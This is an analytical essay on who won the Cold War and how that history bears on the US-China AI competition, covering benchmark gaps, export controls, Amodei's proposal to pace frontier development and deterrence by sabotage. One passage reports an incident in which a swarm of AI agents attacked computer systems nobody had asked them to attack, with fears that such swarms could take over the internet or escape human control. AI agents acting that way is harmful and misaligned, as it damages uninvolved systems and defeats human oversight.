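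It is also unclear whether Russia lost. According to slides posted by the Gorbachev Foundation (2019), today's Russian Federation was never a party to the Cold War. It was then one republic within the Soviet Union, and its elected leaders helped to break the union up. This oversimplifies, because Russia took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Westad thinks Russia "lost it big", and reports that the average life span of Russian men fell from 66 years in 1985 to less than 58 in 1995. But nobody occupied or disarmed Russia, whereas the Allies did both to Germany in 1945.

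The two governments may also have had different goals. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Soviet officials did not call the rivalry a war, and generally cared more about gaining American respect than about outright victory. If respect was the goal, they came closest in 1972, when Nixon went to Moscow and signed arms agreements with Brezhnev as an equal.

### What each side would have called victory

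In *The Cold War and Its Aftermath*, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1992) suggests comparing the outcome with what each side would have accepted as a victory ten or more years before the war ended. This is a good test because it stops people from choosing a standard to fit the result.

| What would have counted as victory | What happened |
|---|---|
| For the West: a united Germany, with at least the eastern part neutral | Germany united inside NATO |
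| For the West: milder communist governments in central Europe, still tied to Moscow | Those governments fell, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved |
| For the Soviet Union: NATO gone, western Europe and Japan neutral, American forces out of both | None of this |
| For the Soviet Union: a communist world richer than the capitalist one by about 1980 | The Soviet economy never reached 60 percent of the American one |

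The West got more than it had hoped for, and the Soviet Union achieved none of its aims. Brzezinski compares the result to the defeats of Napoleon in 1815 and Germany in 1918.

He wrote these definitions in 1992, when he knew the result, and as Carter's national security adviser he had been one of the Soviet Union's firmest opponents. But at least two of the standards are older. The Soviet Communist Party published its economic target in the early 1960s, and Kennan wrote in 1947 that American policy should aim at "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". Soviet power mellowed under Gorbachev and then broke up. Kennan and other skeptics "never tell you how they define victory", according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford. By Kennan's own 1947 definition, his policy succeeded.

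The answer depends on the measure. By 1991 the United States was far ahead in wealth, allies and prestige, but it had no useful lead in nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate after a first strike.

### When it ended

Thomas Blanton's *The End of the Cold War* collects several rival dates for when it ended. The table adds the dates chosen by Brzezinski and by Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991. Matlock explains his choice in the Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011).

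| Proposed end | Event | Who proposed it | The Soviet position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 7, 1988 | Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations | Matlock | Union and alliance intact |
| August 1989 | A non-communist becomes prime minister of Poland | Blanton, for Europe | Losing its first ally |
| December 1989 | Bush and Gorbachev meet at Malta | Gorbachev | Union intact, most allied governments gone |
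| November 19, 1990 | Summit in Paris after German unification | Brzezinski | Union weakening, Germany united in NATO |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | Charles Krauthammer, an American columnist | Gone |

Who won depends largely on when the Cold War is said to have ended. In December 1988 two superpowers were settling their differences, but by the end of 1991 only one of them existed. In a 2014 article that Blattman (2014) quotes in *The common assumption that the West forced the collapse of the Soviet*, Matlock wrote that the Cold War "ended by negotiation to the advantage of both sides". Matlock treats the end of the rivalry, the end of communist rule and the breakup of the Soviet Union as separate events. When the producer of a television history showed him an ending with the Russian flag rising over the Kremlin, Matlock objected that the Cold War had been over for at least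 two years by then, and the producer replied that this was "not dramatic".

Bush's conduct supports Matlock on the breakup. On August 1, 1991, he told the Ukrainian parliament that Americans would not support "suicidal nationalism", which would have made little sense if he had been trying to destroy the Soviet Union. Matlock also said, according to the Wilson Center's *Reagan and Gorbachev*, that talk of having "won" was anathema to the administration's view. Bush gave his victory speech later, at the start of an election year.

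But December 1988 is too early. Gorbachev had announced troop cuts and dropped the doctrine of international class struggle, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called "the most astounding statement of surrender in the history of ideological struggle". A later Soviet leader could have reversed both. In March 1989 Gorbachev was still telling Hungarian communists that reform had limits, including "the safekeeping of socialism", and Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, suspected the Soviets of buying time. The evidence was much better by the Malta meeting in December 1989, because most of the communist governments in eastern Europe had fallen and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks.

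If the Cold War ended in 1989 or 1990, its outcome was negotiated but uneven, since Gorbachev gave way on nearly every major dispute in Europe. Still, Brzezinski overstates the Soviet defeat when he calls the Paris summit the equivalent of Germany's capitulation in 1918. The treaty that both alliances signed there limited NATO's tanks, artillery and aircraft as well as the Warsaw Pact's.

### The Moon race had a finishing line

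The United States clearly won one Cold War contest, the race to the Moon, because Kennedy picked a goal that it had a good chance of reaching first. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, and on April 12, 1961, it put the first person into orbit. Eight days later Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether there was any dramatic space program "in which we could win". Wernher von Braun, who led the development of America's large rockets, advised against racing to build a laboratory in orbit, since Soviet rockets were already powerful enough to launch one. A Moon landing would require a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their head start would be much smaller. In May Kennedy promised a landing before the end of the decade.

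The Soviet government approved its own Moon landing program only in 1964 and kept it secret. The program's giant rocket, the N1, failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. Two Americans walked on the Moon on July 20, 1969, and for about twenty years afterward Soviet officials maintained that they had never been racing to get there.

The Moon race had two competitors, a yes-or-no measure, a date, and a permanent result, unlike a lead in missiles or wealth, which can disappear. Even so, the winner depended on the goal Kennedy chose. If he had declared in 1960 that the race was to put a person in orbit, the Soviet Union would have won.

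The Moon race was also safe to lose, because defeat hurt the Soviet Union's prestige but did not make the country easier to attack. Soviet leaders therefore had no reason to threaten war over it. The landing also did little to settle the larger rivalry, and six years later many people thought the Soviet Union was winning.

### Asking in 1957, 1975, 1991 and today

In late 1957, just after Sputnik, many Americans would have said the Soviet Union was winning, although the missile gap they feared did not exist.

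In 1975 the case that the Soviet Union was winning was stronger, since it had reached parity with the United States, which had just lost in Vietnam. The Soviet economy was already slowing down, but Brzezinski recalls that in the second half of the decade the Soviet Union seemed to be "genuinely preparing to dictate the outcome". Chinese leaders, though hostile to Moscow, also believed that the Soviet Union was rising and the United States declining in the long run, so from their point of view, Westad writes, "the wrong Superpower collapsed".

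By the end of 1991 hardly anyone would have said that the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, but some Americans doubted that their own country had. American Heritage's *Dr. Strangelove* quotes Paul Tsongas, a Democratic candidate for president in 1992, as saying, "The Cold War is over. Japan won." Japan had grown rich under American protection, and in 1995 its output per person was still more than 30 percent above the American level. It then grew slowly for decades, and Tsongas's joke now looks wrong. Anyone who now says that China won the Cold War is making the same kind of claim, and it could prove just as wrong.

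Americans and Europeans are less confident today than they were in 1992. The Atlantic Council's *Russian Illusions* (2026) accepts that the West won the Cold War but argues that it lost the era that followed. A commentary in The National (2025) calls the American victory hollow, partly because the loss of the Soviet Union as a common enemy released extremist forces in American politics. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended any hope that the post-Cold War settlement in Europe was secure.

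These are good reasons to think that the winners used their victory badly, but weaker reasons to deny that they won. The Allies won the First World War, even though they were fighting Germany again 21 years later. Only the result of the contest itself has to last, and much of it has lasted for 35 years: Germany is united, Poland is in NATO, and no government is trying to restore the Soviet economic system.

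### Did American pressure win it?

Bush and Kennan were partly arguing about who deserved credit, which is a separate question from who won. If one side in a two-sided contest collapses, the other side wins, whoever caused the collapse.

Peter Schweizer, a writer at the Hoover Institution, has made one of the best-known cases for Reagan. The Claremont Review of Books describes his *Reagan's War* as an expanded version of *Victory*, his 1994 book about a secret strategy to hasten the Soviet collapse. In Schweizer's account, the Reagan administration saw that the Soviet economy was weak and put pressure on it by restricting sales of western technology, arming Afghan rebels, helping the banned Polish trade union Solidarity, and encouraging Saudi Arabia to pump more oil, which lowered the price of the Soviet Union's main export. The military build-up and the planned missile shield then threatened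 to start a new arms race that the Soviet Union could not afford.

The best evidence for this is Gorbachev's 1986 warning to the Politburo about the arms race, but he later contradicted it. In an interview that Kaiser (2004) recounts in *Gorbachev*, he said that the Soviet Union "could have withstood any arms race", and that he had begun his reforms because a country rich in resources could not supply its people with toothpaste. The 1986 remark deserves more weight because he made it in private and at the time, although he was also trying to persuade his colleagues to accept concessions.

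The timing does not fit Schweizer's account very well. Soviet leaders worried about decline before Reagan took office, and they responded to the pressure of 1983 with fear and alerts. The concessions came from a new leader, after Reagan had begun to seek talks. Saudi Arabia also had its own reason to pump more oil, because it had been losing customers to other producers.

Other writers therefore credit a different side of Reagan. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry's 1992 essay "Who Won the Cold War?" gives more weight to his hatred of nuclear weapons and to the attraction of Western societies than to his military build-up. Melvyn Leffler argues in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that Reagan's sincerity reassured Gorbachev, and that Reagan helped win the Cold War "by focusing on ways to end it". The historian John Lewis Gaddis credits a handful of bold leaders, whom he calls "the saboteurs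 of the status quo" (quoted in The Stanford Review's *Did Ronald Reagan Win the Cold War?*). Gorbachev was one of them, so on Gaddis's account a Soviet leader helped bring about the American victory.

Kennan argued that "cold war extremism" had delayed the change of the late 1980s, because Soviet hard-liners tightened their control at home whenever American leaders seemed committed to a military solution. His argument fits 1983 but not the 1970s, when American policy softened during détente and Brezhnev's government used the calm to send weapons to Africa and continued to imprison dissidents. Neither pressure nor friendliness reliably changed the Soviet Union until it had a leader who wanted change.

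### Did everyone lose?

Gorbachev told Kaiser, "I think we all lost the Cold War, particularly the Soviet Union," and added that each side had lost $10 trillion. Five years later he told The Washington Times (2009) that "we were all victors in the end" because the spending had stopped. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that both countries lost from the Cold War and gained from ending it.

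The $10 trillion is Gorbachev's own round number, but spending that much would have burdened the Soviet Union more than the United States. Even by the CIA's generous estimates, the Soviet economy was never more than 57 percent as large as the American one, so the same spending would have taken at least 1.75 times as large a share of it. The United States also recovered some of the money as its military spending fell from about 6 percent of the economy in the mid-1980s to about 3 percent in the late 1990s.

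The people who died were mostly neither American nor Soviet. The figures below are common estimates, and those for total deaths are very uncertain.

| War | Total deaths | American or Soviet military deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–1953 | 2 to 3 million | about 37,000 American |
| Vietnam, to 1975 | 1.3 to 3.1 million | about 58,000 American |
| Afghanistan, 1979–1989 | 0.5 to 2 million | about 15,000 Soviet |
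| Angola, 1975–2002 | about 500,000 | few |
| Guatemala, 1960–1996 | about 200,000 | few |

American and Soviet troops account for 1 to 3 percent of these deaths. The superpowers did not cause all the rest. Guatemala's war grew out of disputes over land and the treatment of its Maya population, and Angola's continued for a decade after the Soviet collapse. But Westad says in Harvard Gazette's *The Cold War's endless ripples* (2018) that the conflicts in Afghanistan and southern Africa would probably not have happened without the ideological struggle. He thinks the worst failure was that people did cruel things they would otherwise have avoided because they were so afraid of the other side winning.

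The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein go further in their book *We All Lost the Cold War*, arguing that the competition reinforced itself. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein 1995), an article based on the book, describes how each government armed to deter the other but alarmed it instead. Brezhnev expected his missiles to protect the Soviet Union from nuclear blackmail, but they helped Reagan win the 1980 election and gave him a reason for his own build-up. Lebow and Stein compare deterrence to arsenic, once used as a medicine. They argue that a small dose made both sides cautious, but that the superpowers "overdosed".

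Lebow and Stein also tested whether American strength had restrained the Soviet Union. They asked scholars and former officials to rank Soviet challenges by gravity, then compared the rankings with the nuclear balance. The challenges were most serious around 1948 to 1952 and 1959 to 1962, when the United States was far ahead. From 1982 to 1985, when many Americans feared they were vulnerable, Soviet behavior was restrained. Lebow and Stein conclude that leaders took risks when they were desperate and often let good opportunities pass. This counts against the boldness hypothesis, but the people ranking the challenges already knew how each crisis had turned out. A third, smaller peak, from 1979 to 1982, leaves out the interventions in Angola and Ethiopia, where Soviet leaders did take advantage of American weakness.

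Their claim that deterrence prolonged the Cold War is harder to test. According to Kirkus Reviews, they extend it to Reagan, arguing that his spending delayed Soviet reform. But the arms race heavily burdened the Soviet economy, and a government with more money might have put off reform for longer. The competition could have both prolonged the hostility and hastened the Soviet Union's collapse.

Even if everyone lost in Lebow and Stein's sense, one side could still have won. Suppose that cooperation after 1945 would have left each country with a score of 10, and that the Cold War left the United States with 8 and the Soviet Union with 2. Both lost compared with cooperation, but the United States finished 6 points ahead. Similarly, the Soviet Union suffered far more than its allies in the Second World War, but that doesn't mean it lost the war.

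### One of the two states is gone

The best reply to the skeptics is that the United States still exists and the Soviet Union does not. It is hard to find a more one-sided end to a rivalry between great powers that did not fight each other. The Hoover Institution essay points out that the Berlin Wall and the Gulag are gone too. After 1991 Russia copied its opponent's elections and markets, however badly, while no American party proposed copying Soviet planning. Many communists also stopped defending communism. Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled Bulgaria for 35 years, said that if he could start again he would not even be a communist.

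The Hoover essay also cites prominent Russians who agree that the United States won. This is weaker evidence, because people whose country has suffered a disaster may prefer to blame a foreign enemy. Matlock says almost all Russians now believe that American pressure brought down the Soviet Union, and that this is the opposite of the truth. Communism also survived as a form of government, most importantly in China, where the party kept its monopoly on power but gave up most central planning.

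In any ordinary sense of the word, then, the United States and its allies won the political contest with the Soviet state. They had not defeated the Russian people, and Soviet citizens and eastern Europeans had done much to bring that state down. Winning also did not make Americans safe from nuclear weapons. When Gorbachev resigned on December 25, 1991, he handed control of the Soviet arsenal to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, and its missiles could still reach the United States. In the speech where he announced the victory, Bush also asked Congress to keep paying for missile defense, because "too many people in too many countries have access to nuclear arms".

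## Who appears to be ahead in AI, and can that race have a winner?

In 1975, which side was winning the Cold War depended on whether people counted warheads, wealth, allies or prestige. The same is true of the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence, where the leader depends on the measure. At the end of 2026, American companies have the best models, the trained systems behind chatbots and other AI products, but China leads in several other areas.

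The table draws on tests by the company Artificial Analysis (2026) and an article about them on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). It also draws on Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index and a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), in which the researchers Kyle Chan and David Edelman compare the two countries.

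| Measure | Who is ahead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | United States | All of the top ten places in early December; the best Chinese model was twelfth |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | China | DeepSeek and Z.ai had the strongest ones in October, and Moonshot released a stronger one in November |
| Chips | United States | One leading American company has at least 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek |
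| Electricity | China | More spare capacity on the grid, and more new power on the way |
| Private investment | United States | About $286 billion |
| Research | China | 41 percent of the top papers |
| Use in industry | Probably China | More robots, and a government policy of putting AI into every part of the economy |

The lead in chips probably matters most for building new models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the democracies as well ahead in computing power, but Chinese models as not far behind American ones. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, supports controls on chip exports to China and benefits from them. Chan, who does not sell AI, also thinks the controls are slowing Chinese companies. But he adds that they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so the American lead in chips may not last.

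Some leads have reversed within months. In June, Edelman said American companies were using Chinese open models because those models cost 5 percent as much as American ones. By December, according to Huxiu, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored much higher.

### Three points behind, or eighteen

In October 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts the model at 55 points on the company's index, three behind the leader. Within days Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests, and the same model scored 46, twelve points behind. By December 8 the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one had 47, a gap of 18. So nine of the 15 points by which the gap grew came from changing the tests, and six came from new models.

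The new index may well be more accurate. About 60 percent of it now depends on questions or answers that the company keeps private, so developers cannot train their models on them. If Chinese models had done well partly because the old tests were public, the gap was already wide before the index changed. But another equally reasonable choice of tests would have produced a different gap.

On the December index, the best Chinese model scored 28 percent below the best American one. Other estimates of the gap published in 2026 are far smaller. Stanford's researchers put it at 2.7 percent in the spring. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg analysts put it at 6 percent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, but the American estimates from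 earlier in the year were similar.

Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are. If one model answers 98 percent of questions correctly and another 95 percent, the gap seems to be about 3 percent, but the second makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

A gap in months is easier to interpret. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the frontier since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American companies made every frontier model in that time. But scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so the gap depends on how one estimates progress between releases. Suppose that American models score 50 in January and 58 in May, and a Chinese model scores 55 in September. The gap is four months if we count from the first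 American model that was better, and eight if we count from the last one that was worse. A straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of five and a half months.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

A lead in AI is harder to measure than a lead in missiles. American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force, but they agreed on what counted as a missile, and satellite photographs eventually settled their argument over the number. Satellite photographs of data centers don't show what the models inside can do, and companies don't release all their models.

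A general can also learn most of what he needs to know about a missile from its range and explosive power, but the same AI model can be close to the best at one task and far behind at another. In July 2026 American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world at the time. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 percent on it, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

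It is also unclear how much of China's AI capability depends on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate capabilities that China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it gets from the United States. It gets the second kind through methods such as smuggling chips, espionage, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Some Chinese progress would therefore slow if American companies slowed down, whereas Soviet factories would have kept producing missiles at the same rate if the United States had stopped building them in 1965.

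### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that was cheaper than similar American ones. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and its release caused American technology stocks to lose about $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik was better than he may have intended. Sputnik and DeepSeek's model were real achievements that led many people to a wrong conclusion about who was ahead. The people who followed Chinese AI most closely were less surprised. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that his company had been watching DeepSeek for over a year. He had thought that three to five companies, all American, could build models at or near the frontier. He added one Chinese company to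 that list and concluded that export controls had become more important. As in 1957, the shock strengthened the case for competing harder among people who did not believe their country had fallen behind.

In July 2026, some analysts again thought a Chinese model, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). By mid-September, K3 had dropped from third place to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), and by December no Chinese model was in the top ten.

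Experts' estimates changed much less than these impressions did. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that this gap had broadly held. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well in simulated attacks as an Anthropic model from June.

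American officials mostly say their country is ahead. In clips that Brookings plays, President Donald Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". But Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warns that the country "cannot lose" the AI arms race. American officials in 1950 believed much the same about the atomic bomb, that their country was ahead but must not lose the race.

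### Races that were not real

In his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argued that well-meaning people had twice helped to build up nuclear arsenals because they mistakenly believed they were in a race. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. German officials decided against a full-scale bomb program in 1942, but the Americans did not learn this until late 1944, and nearly all of the scientists kept working on the bomb afterward. Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans at RAND because he believed in the missile gap, and learned in 1961 that it did not exist. Belfield wanted people in AI to examine the evidence carefully before deciding that they were racing China.

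Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission and underestimating Germany could have been disastrous. Continuing as before after the evidence changed was the clearer mistake.

There is a good case that the race to AGI, or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, is another such mistake. Chan describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They take AI very seriously but mainly want to use it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) said that AGI was not their goal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* makes a similar argument, and adds that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned, while the idea of a race makes Americans unwilling to cooperate.

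Some of the Americans who talk most about a race also profit from it, as Convair did from the missile gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon budget to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

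But the analogy has an important weakness. Neither the German bomb nor the missile gap existed, whereas Chinese companies do release models a few months behind the best American ones. Chan accepts that some of their founders talk about AGI. Edelman thinks Americans use the idea of a race mostly to justify policies they already wanted, but that China has a real political and economic drive behind it. China's leaders could also change their aims before an observer could notice, and a company that wants a better model for factories does much of the same work as one that wants AGI.

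The competition to build better models is real, but there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI first. It could start if it became convinced that the United States was about to succeed. The false belief in a missile gap helped start a real arms race in much the same way.

### Could a lead become permanent?

The United States lost its atomic monopoly after four years and its large lead in missiles after about ten. Some people think a lead in AI would last longer. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (September 2026), the columnist Marc Thiessen argued that a country that fell behind during the Cold War could always build more missiles, but one that falls behind in AI may never catch up. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, who reasons that companies use each generation of AI to build the next, so whoever has the better AI also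 improves faster.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what this would take. Suppose that AI speeds up AI research so much that each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then one and a half. A follower makes the same progress six months later. Both stop at a capability of 16 because they run out of chips or electricity.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
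|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 9 | 4 | 1.4 | about 3 times |
| 10.5 | 8 | 1.7 | about 5 times |
| 11.25 | 16 | 1.8 | about 9 times |
| 15 | 16 | 4 | 4 times |
| 17.25 | 16 | 16 | none |

Brose is right that the follower would fall further behind for a while. But it would still reach each level six months after the leader, and once the leader hit a limit, the follower would catch up. The lead could become permanent if there were no limit, or none for a very long time. It could also become permanent if the follower had too few chips to repeat what the leader did, which is plausible for China today, or if the leader used the months when it is nine times stronger to stop the follower altogether.

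The example also assumes that nothing leaks. A follower that can copy the leader's methods or distill its models can complete each step faster than the leader did. So far, a good deal has leaked. Washington accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and since 2023 Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind on Epoch AI's measure. The United States can reduce leaks. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would lengthen the American lead without making it permanent.

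This record comes almost entirely from a time when people did most AI research, so it can't rule out Brose's scenario. Still, he is forecasting a kind of growth that nobody has yet seen at full strength.

### No finishing line

Kennedy could promise a Moon landing because everyone would know when it had happened. Edelman doubts that AGI will be as easy to recognize. He expects no announcement or sudden change, and thinks one could already argue that some form of AGI exists. If he is right, countries could declare victory at different times.

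There may also be more than one race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because they lack chips. Edelman compares this with 5G mobile networks, where the United States invested heavily but still came to worry about depending on foreign equipment. A country with the world's best model could benefit less than a rival that used a slightly worse one in all its factories.

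The competitors are also hard to define. The American frontier consists of three companies that compete fiercely with each other. Gul describes the Chinese side as a changing group of dozens, so a lead over DeepSeek or Moonshot would not be a lasting lead over China.

These objections are strong against treating AI as a race like the one to the Moon, but weaker against Thiessen and Brose, because a country with overwhelmingly capable AI might know it had won even without a finishing line. That depends on whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would make factories, 5G networks and the number of rivals unimportant.

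### Amodei's plan to slow down

The dispute over a Chinese lead became more urgent when Amodei (2026), the head of a leading American company, proposed slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet.

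His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

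Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research before models become dangerously capable, without halting training or giving up the American lead. But he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted and summarized in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

These two aims are hard to combine. If the lead is about seven months, the United States can slow down by no more than seven months, well short of a year or two. A longer delay would require China to slow down too, or tighter controls to lengthen the lead. The argument by tilmanr and Schaeffer could help him. If half (an invented figure) of China's progress came from American models and chips, a Chinese company seven months behind would need about 14 months to catch up with American companies that had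 stopped.

The steps Anthropic has taken so far are much smaller than that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

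Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how it would come about. He wants to know which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a better score would turn into military domination. Amodei's example is AI-controlled drones, and Bauschard points out that they also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains.

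This is a fair criticism of the essay, but the point about factories can also support Amodei. China is already strong in manufacturing and robots, so better models might be the main thing it lacks. Bauschard also says Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. The passage he quotes doesn't quite support this, because Amodei says there that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and would be dangerous even if they kept control.

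Other critics object to the plan for opposite reasons. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that it gives away too much. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Amodei design it, because Anthropic is winning the commercial race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down.

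The Chinese government has a similar reason for suspicion, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept the export controls that hold China back. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", according to *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026). The Soviet Union signed its first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after it had caught up with the United States.

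## Would a wide lead or a close race in AI be more dangerous?

Amodei wants the United States to use some of its lead in AI to improve safety, so he assumes that a lead makes the world safer. Whether it does depends on the danger. Competition in AI could cause a war between the United States and China. It could also rush a developer into building AI that causes a catastrophic accident or escapes human control. A wide lead gives the leader time to be careful, which should make an accident less likely. But it also gives the other country more reason to fear what the leader will do next, which may make war more likely.

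### Sabotage as deterrence

In 2025, Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to stop any country from winning outright. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centers if necessary. Because every government would expect this, none would try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the proposal "compelling" but rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead.

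The proposal resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but under this proposal a government would have to strike before any harm had occurred, based on what it thought was happening inside another country's computers. A company training a better model for factories looks much like one making a bid for dominance. The KGB faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when it resorted to collecting reports about blood drives and parking lots to try to detect a decision its opponent had not yet carried out.

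The threat also works only if the follower believes it is about to lose something vital. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that American companies could keep their progress secret. But it notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they stay skeptical, China is less likely to attack, but the threat of an attack will also do less to restrain the United States.

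*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American victory as a threat to its survival and might use force to prevent it. So it is inconsistent to expect the winner to dominate the world and the loser to do nothing. This is a good argument against people who hold both assumptions, but it does not show that either is true. If superintelligence would not be decisive, there is less reason to race and less reason to attack.

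### Would the leader attack first?

The best-known study of preventive attack over AI suggests that the leader may be the greater worry. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the chance of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be relatively more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables they use:

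1. what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
2. how well the various forms of preventive action would work
3. what those actions would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

Pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and expect the change to be fast and the advantage to last. Nearly the same conditions produce war in the preventive-war model.

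The finding about monopolies fits the early Cold War, when the Americans who proposed attacking the Soviet Union did so while their country had an atomic monopoly or a large lead to protect. No president took their advice, which is consistent with the low overall estimate. One or two cases are weak evidence for a forecast about AI, but the history shows that the side that is ahead can feel threatened by the prospect of losing its lead.

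A country that is behind has options besides attacking the leader. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the RAND researcher Karl Mueller points out that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first. It could then copy what they had done and concentrate on using it better. An attack would interrupt the research it hoped to copy.

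China's ability to follow this plan depends partly on the United States. Chip controls and measures against distillation lengthen the American lead, but they also make copying harder. If Chinese leaders decided they could no longer catch up by copying, sabotage would appeal to them more.

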